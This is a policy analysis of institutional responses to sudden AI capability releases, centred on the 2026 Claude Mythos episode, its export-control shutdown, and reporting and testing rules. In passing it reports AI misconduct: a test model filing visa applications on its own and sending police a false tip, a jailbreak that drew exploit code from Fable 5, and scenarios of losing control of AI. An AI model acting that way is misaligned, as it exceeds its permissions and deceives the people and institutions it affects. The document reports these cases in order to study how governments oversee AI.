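# Standing and event-triggered institutions for responding to sudden AI capability releases

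## What a sudden capability release is, and the ways to organise a response

A sudden capability release happens when a company releases an AI model with abilities that governments and other institutions had not prepared for and must respond to within days or weeks. The term also covers cases where a company discovers such abilities in its own testing. These abilities might include finding exploitable flaws in software or helping a novice work with a pathogen. The best-known case so far is Claude Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. By the end of June the US government had started a voluntary scheme for testing such models before release, banned access to Mythos, and then lifted the ban.

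These surprises arise partly because models can gain dangerous skills without being trained for them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that advanced cybersecurity skill emerged when companies trained models as software engineers, and they expect AI for biological research to bring weapons-relevant knowledge in much the same way. A government therefore cannot predict these dangers from companies' product plans. The pace of development makes this worse. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that his government's AI testers believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

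A government can organise its response to such an event by keeping a permanent body, writing rules in advance that take effect only when needed, or gathering the right people once the news breaks. Most governments do some of each, usually without having planned the combination.

### How it differs from an accident

Rules written for accidents, in which something goes wrong and someone is harmed, tend not to cover sudden capability releases. After such a release, the model may be working exactly as its developer intended, and nobody may have been harmed yet.

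*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, applies them to ten incidents, and compares the results with existing law. It finds that most legal reporting duties start only after harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, all four categories of "serious incident" require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. The paper finds only one SB 53 provision that applies without confirmed harm, which covers models that deceive their own developer to get around controls.

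Gomez and colleagues borrow their remedy from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to three kinds of event: a model helping someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control of a model. They justify acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. But the scheme begins with events in live use, so a dangerous ability that a company finds in the laboratory would not count as an incident.

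Releases also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no authority can recall the copies once they are in circulation, and attackers can remove the safeguards. The US government's testing centre has assessed open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, but testing cannot reverse a release. If a hosted model's weights are stolen, it can become almost as hard to recall as an open-weight model.

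Withdrawing a model does not undo everything either, because people can still exploit software flaws they have already found with it. It then matters how long defenders need. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos easy to deal with in some ways, because software makers such as Mozilla used a private version to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. A hosted model with cyber skills is thus about the mildest case a government could expect, while an open-weight model with biological skills would be among the worst.

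### Three forms of institution

A **standing institution** has permanent staff, a budget and a mandate, whether or not there is an emergency. An **event-triggered institution** is a body or power that has rules set in advance but takes effect only when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a measurement (a test score, a number of cases) or a judgement. An **ad hoc group** is a set of decision-makers who come together after the event has begun, with no rules set in advance.

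Most of the AI bodies that governments have built so far are standing ones, and most of them test models. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department that tests advanced models and briefs ministers. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for it (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Britain also has newer political bodies above the institute. The Prime Minister already had an AI Taskforce, and on 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

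The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its tasks, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

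On 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six developers. Its head, the Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Of the American bodies, the force is the closest to an ad hoc group that is starting to become permanent. Government testers from several countries also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which publishes shared testing practices.

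### Which parts stand and which are triggered

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that states need to know, well before a danger threshold, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. Adding the information that tells those people to act gives the four parts of any emergency arrangement: information, people, legal authority and resources. Each part can be permanent, depend on a trigger, or be missing, so labelling a whole institution "standing" or "triggered" hides most of what matters about it.

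The table covers an emergency committee, a group of outside experts that the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes for one outbreak; a standby credit line, which the International Monetary Fund arranges with a country before any crisis; the bankers who met in New York in 1998 to rescue the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management; and an AI security institute like the British or American one.

| | Information | People | Legal authority | Resources |
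|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health emergency committee | Standing: countries have a duty to report | Mixed: a permanent roster of experts, a new committee for each event | Triggered: the WHO's head can declare an emergency and issue non-binding advice | None of its own |
| Standby credit line | Standing: regular checks on the country's economy | Standing: the lender's staff and board | Standing: both sides sign the terms beforehand | Triggered: the money is ready and the country draws on it |
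| Ad hoc bank rescue group | Ad hoc: the bankers learned the fund's position during the crisis | Ad hoc, though a standing central bank called the meeting | None: each bank had to consent | Ad hoc: the bankers negotiated their shares on the spot |
| AI security institute | Standing, but dependent on developers' cooperation | Standing | None to stop a release | Standing budget for testing; defences come from other bodies |

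Every row combines more than one kind of arrangement. Even the bank rescue, the most improvised of the four, depended on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which already knew whom to call. The AI institutes, by contrast, have testers at work all year, but the power to act on a bad result belongs to another part of government, if anyone has it. When the US government banned Mythos, the order did not come from its testing centre. Calls for "a standing body" for AI emergencies are therefore incomplete, because a government may already have one that lacks the power to act on what it finds.

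### Three tests of a response

**Speed** is easiest to judge as a sum of delays:

response time = notice + recognition + convening + authorisation + delivery

Notice is the time between a developer discovering the ability and the government hearing of it. Recognition lasts until officials understand that the matter is serious, which usually requires them to test the model or trust somebody who has. Convening is the time it takes to get the decision-makers into one conversation. Authorisation ends with a lawful decision, and delivery ends when that decision has a practical effect, such as closing access, installing patches or getting equipment into hospitals. Some steps can overlap, since lawyers can draft an order while testers are still working, so adding the five times together gives the slowest case.

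Writing the delay as a sum guards against the common mistake of spending effort on its most visible part. Suppose a laboratory takes three weeks to tell anyone about a dangerous result and ministers then take two days to meet. A crisis committee that can assemble within the hour cuts the total from 23 days to 21. Permanent testers shorten recognition and powers agreed in advance shorten authorisation, but neither helps if the company stays silent. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that, after the Mythos ban, executives who find biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to tell the administration. If they are right, a heavy-handed response to one release lengthens the notice delay for the next.

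The total time has to fit within the time the event allows. For an open-weight model, most of that time falls before publication, so pre-release access, a government's chance to test a model before the public can use it, matters a great deal there. The British government expects the time to shrink. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it says it is preparing for incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It says these incidents could play out "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed for.

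**Accountability** means that someone known decides, gives reasons, and can be reviewed by a court, a legislature or an independent auditor. Recent American practice falls short in several ways. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that same month but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check a decision against the standard behind it. The informal arrangement might bring the centre prominence and money by placing it closer to the president. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a full explanation would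 show an attacker what to try, but a closed legislative committee can still hear the reasons. Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him.

**Preparedness** means that people, tools and plans exist before the event. Wasil, Smith and colleagues had called for it before the present alarm, asking the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) for an AI emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff, written plans with explicit triggers, and regular drills. A government can sometimes act quickly without being prepared. It can order a company to switch off a hosted model with almost no preparation, but that may be the only thing it can do quickly.

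Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried to measure how much a government can improvise in an AI crisis. They listed 65 things a government might need to do, wrote 28 scenarios, and asked whether a competent government could do each thing in time in each scenario without specific preparation. They assessed 13 of the 65 and judged that all but one generally needed work beforehand. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so failing at any one of them could make the whole response fail. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and treats the numbers as tentative. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a half-built response would be half as good as a complete one.

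### The case for each form

The best argument for standing bodies is that it is hard to learn how to respond during an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that the regimes for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure all decide in advance who will convene people, and argues that AI leaves less room for learning by doing because the potential damage is growing while the time to respond shrinks. A permanent team also has a baseline to compare the new model with.

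Dormant arrangements appeal to people who worry about both an emergency and the agency that might remain after it. They cost little between events, and they assign responsibilities in advance without anyone having to predict when an event will happen. Because the rules define both the trigger and the powers it activates, officials have less room to turn emergency measures into everyday control.

Supporters of improvised responses can argue that plans seldom anticipate the crisis that occurs. Influenza topped Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not account for the symptomless spread that defined COVID-19. A group formed for the event can bring in the people who understand it and disband afterwards.

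History supports more than one of these positions. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues cite work by the think tank Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, where response networks formed during the crisis rather than before it. They take this as a reason to build such networks early. An improviser could fairly reply that the networks did form. Which position is right probably depends on the danger. In the pilot, existing agencies could absorb part of a cyber or biological emergency, but far less of one in which an AI system escapes control. The biological result also calls for caution, because a health ministry that can coordinate at short notice cannot produce a vaccine at short notice, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins count biology among the threats that improvisation handles worst.

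## How governments responded to Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

The US government had no plan for Mythos and improvised its response. Rough estimates of the five delays are possible because Anthropic published dates for its own actions, in one case to the minute, and officials from rival camps talked to reporters.

Two models carry the name Claude Mythos, and accounts often confuse them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access. On 9 June it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, along with Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for general use. The June ban covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

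### A limited release

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), is the main account of what the first model, Mythos Preview, could do. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. The maintainers had fixed these examples before Anthropic described them.

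The claim has support from outside the company, which has reasons to talk up its product. Mozilla said its Firefox team fixed more security bugs with Mythos in April than in the previous 15 months combined (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*).

Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could scan their own code before attackers had anything comparable. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity,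 and they were finding it harder to verify, disclose and patch flaws than to discover them.

No public body had drawn up either list. This was a serious limitation because Anthropic and the government were on bad terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let his department use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey calls the result a self-inflicted blind spot, since a company with that label has trouble telling officials clearly what is coming.

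### The bank meeting

The first official response came on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the quick response was partly luck.

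The rest probably came from early warning. Anthropic said on 7 April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that the bank meeting was undoubtedly a result of those talks. The Fed's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, later called such discussions "extremely beneficial", though according to GARP, an association of risk managers, she also said that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to the model.

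Some of the officials giving the warning did not have access to Mythos either. A week after the meeting, the Treasury was asking for the model so that it could look for weaknesses, according to Semafor. On 21 April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, still had no access, although some other agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the agency could not use the model to scan for weaknesses.

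### Eight weeks of argument

The US government did not produce a policy until June, partly because of a dispute over who was in charge. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the response to the security threat. Several unnamed officials cited in Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026) said Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. The article also describes a disagreement over which of the two men was responsible for what. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, did not usually deal with AI policy, but she took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

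Officials also disagreed about how much control the government should have. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models might have to prove themselves safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Wiles publicly rejected the idea that evening, and Hassett later said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that American companies were not the main worry. He said Chinese and other developers would have similar cyber abilities within about six months, so the urgent task was to strengthen the country's defences. Security officials on the other side feared that criminals or China would exploit the models. The Daily Beast placed Wiles and Bessent between the two camps, in favour of a scheme in which companies would voluntarily tell the government about their work.

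There was also disagreement about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. In early May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff had to take down the web page and nobody told them why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). One industry source told Axios that companies did not want to "recreate on the fly" a process for every new model.

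A 16-page draft executive order was circulating by 5 May. The White House postponed the signing again on 21 May, which Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes to lobbying by technology billionaires. Politico published a leaked draft the next day. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

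Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the protection of federal systems and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would confirm software flaws and decide which to patch first. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. Under the order, the framework cannot be interpreted as authorising mandatory licensing.

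The next release came a week later, when the government had an order but no working procedure. On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal agencies' technology chiefs still had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The company says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, were probably unavoidable.

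Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June officials began calling Anthropic.

The two sides disagree about those calls. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials at first gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls that followed, and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the concerns. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

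Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon. The department used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

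Anthropic complied but objected that officials had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a "narrow potential jailbreak". It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that the law sets a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's more useful argument, made in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, was that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reached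 a similar verdict after reading the report that the White House had relied on. She told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Administration officials gave Fox Business a contradictory account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic shared it, but its claims and hers are specific enough for others to check. The officials spoke anonymously and offered no test results. Based on the public evidence, the trigger looks weak.

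Officials could have justified a short pause before they were certain, because a company can switch a hosted model back on but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. That argument is less convincing as a defence of the directive's 18-day shutdown, which also took the tool away from people using it to fix software. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the American order cut them off.

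### OpenAI's turn, and the lifting of the ban

After the directive, an administration official said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release (Fortune, 2026). That sounds much like the mandatory clearance that the president had declined to authorise in the executive order less than two weeks earlier.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

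OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected some kind of staged launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July. OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

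The government lifted the Anthropic ban in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing his department's assessment of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back online the next day.

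Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Officials could fairly claim some gains, though Anthropic had been working with them on testing for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this without a ban.

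### How long each step took

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; Treasury and Fed meet the bank chiefs | 0 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 66 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | 84 |
| 15 July | The Fed is still asking for access to Mythos | 99 |

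Notice was not a problem, because Anthropic was talking to officials before it told the public. Recognition and convening were complete on the first day, at least for the banks. Authorisation took 56 days, the longest delay with a known end, and the order only started the timetable for a voluntary framework.

Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos from the start because Anthropic could give it to them without a decision by anyone in Washington. The Federal Reserve was still waiting for it on 15 July, 99 days after it helped warn the banks and 43 days after the executive order.

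The government issued the directive three days after Anthropic released the models that prompted it, so the 66 days to the directive should not count as a response time. The executive order needed rival offices to agree on a new policy, but the Commerce Department already had a power it could use to issue the directive. It did so within hours of the first calls, before the two sides had agreed on what the Amazon report showed.

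### Whether improvising worked

There is a reasonable case that the response worked. Defenders had nine weeks between the first announcement and the wider release of a related model, well over the few weeks that Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought might be enough, and they used the time to find and fix many flaws. The government warned the most exposed industry immediately and reversed its harshest measure in less than three weeks.

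However, most of the credit for those nine weeks belongs to Anthropic, which chose to hold the model back. The head start was also less complete than it looks. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reported that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. Operators of water systems and gas networks seem to have been largely left out of the first group of partners, and their equipment is harder to patch than a web browser. CISA would normally have helped them, but the administration had spent the previous year cutting the agency's budget and staff, as Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported. The White House may also have slowed the defenders down, since Leicht and Phillips-Robins say it reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, partly because computing power was scarce.

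*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, reported that the Fed had gone at least three months without access to the model after calling in the banks to warn them about it. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he had been asking for access on behalf of the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. No one in the government seems to have had the job of deciding which public institutions most needed the model and getting it to them.

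Critics argue that officials did too little for eight weeks and then too much in an afternoon. Just Security describes "ad hoc and wild swings". Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the June episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they played, without a shared set of facts. The two failures were probably connected. If the White House had decided in April who would test models and what finding would justify a recall, the Amazon report could have gone to testers first. CAISI did examine both the original and improved versions of Fable's safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but by then the models were already offline.

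The critics make the stronger case about the government's own conduct, while the favourable reading mostly describes what a cautious company did with a model it could keep on its own servers. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparably capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one had done so on 7 April, the order Trump signed 56 days later, which asked companies to volunteer for testing, would have come too late to stop anyone from getting the model.

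## Learning of a new capability in time

The company that trains a model nearly always learns what it can do before any government does, because the company controls the computers the model runs on and its staff run the first tests. Staff may also use the model in their own work long before customers see it. Rosen and Covino note in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that companies typically deploy their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them.

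Developers can also be late to learn of a new capability. Testers find only the abilities they look for, and a model can misbehave for months before anyone notices. In May 2026 an Anthropic test model filed a visa application with the US State Department, and the company did not discover it until late September. Notice is therefore delayed first until the developer finds out and then until it tells someone, and most reporting laws address only the second delay.

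### Testing before release

A government learns most, and earliest, when it can test a model before anyone outside the company has it. In the United States, the main channel for such testing is the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, which is described in Section 3 of the order.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of how good the model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and designates models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

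The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners rather than from the public launch. If partners get the model a few weeks before the public does, officials could have nearly two months before the public launch. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

Counting back from a release also fails when a company keeps its best model for internal use, because there is no release date and the 30 days never begin. Rosen and Covino saw the same problem in the agreements CAISI already had with developers, which appear to cover only models that companies plan to release. They want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models as well. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone build a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

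Officials finished the framework in August and have kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still cannot tell, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer can still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5 before launch.

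There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. Attackers could learn from a published test which skills the NSA considers decisive, and developers could train models to score just under the line. But most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, as the LessWrong post points out, so an engineer who notices something alarming may not be able to find out whether the government wants it reported. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a short unclassified description of what to report would reveal little that needs to stay secret.

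### Who should do the testing

The order's choice of tester was controversial. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST is only consulted. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide for people considering government work, reports that OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

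The NSA has some of the government's best technical cyber staff, and it knows from classified sources what foreign hackers can already do. A tester without that knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model adds to those abilities. CAISI has worked with developers for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. CAISI's remit also includes biology as well as cyber.

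The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace. A company handing over a model that excels at breaking into computers might reasonably wonder whether it will be used only for testing. The order provides for limits on use and disclosure, but the framework is secret, so it does little to reassure anyone about them.

The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon, and CAISI ran the further tests on GPT-5.6 in the summer. The two agencies could sensibly divide the work, with the NSA running the classified cyber benchmark and CAISI remaining the place where developers bring new models, whatever kind of danger they pose. Testing skill is useful only if developers are willing to come forward.

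### What the law requires developers to report

Legal duties do not depend on goodwill, but nearly all of them concern incidents. The table compares the main deadlines.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
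| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, large models | Training computation reaching 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learning that it will | Two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Learning of the incident | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
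| EU code of practice | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; binds companies that sign |

The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article. The law firm Wiley compares the amended law with California's in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reporting period is shorter and starts sooner. Under the amended text, it starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident happened, even if an internal investigation is still under way. Companies that operate in both states will probably work to New York's deadline.

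In California the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the office or the state's attorney general may, but need not, send reports on to the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an annual summary, with names removed, starting in 2027. Whether the federal government learns of a serious incident at an American laboratory could therefore depend on a state official's decision to pass on the report.

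None of these deadlines would start if a company discovered in testing that its unreleased model could, for example, design a nerve agent. Some lesser-known provisions come closer. California requires large developers to send the state, every three months by default, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market, which informs officials promptly but doesn't guarantee them time to prepare before the release.

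The EU's two-week rule for large models is triggered instead by the amount of computation used in training. A developer can usually predict that figure, so the Commission can hear about a model before it exists. The Commission would know that a large model was coming, but not what it could do. That is still useful to a government with a testing team, because the team can book staff and ask for access. But computation is a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model with a specialised skill would not trigger the rule.

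### The instruction of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, told companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. Until then the administration had, at least nominally, let companies decide whether to report such incidents.

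Anthropic's disclosures prompted the statement. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the company told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any system. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Late on 9 October, Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents.

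In the visa case, about five months passed between the first application and Anthropic's disclosure, but Anthropic had known for only about the last two weeks. An order to report "immediately" would have removed only those two weeks of delay. To shorten the rest, companies would need to monitor what their test models do on the open internet, and the task force said nothing specific about that beyond demanding "concrete safeguards". The State Department apparently did not notice that a machine had submitted 20 of the applications it received.

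The instruction also has little legal force on its face. Curi and colleagues note that it does not define an incident or say what happens to a company that stays silent. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

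### Finding out without the developer

Sometimes someone else makes the discovery first, as Amazon did with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. Information can also come from employees. Since January, California has protected staff who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns, and members of the public can report to the state too. These tips arrive at unpredictable times, but they limit how long a company can expect to keep a secret.

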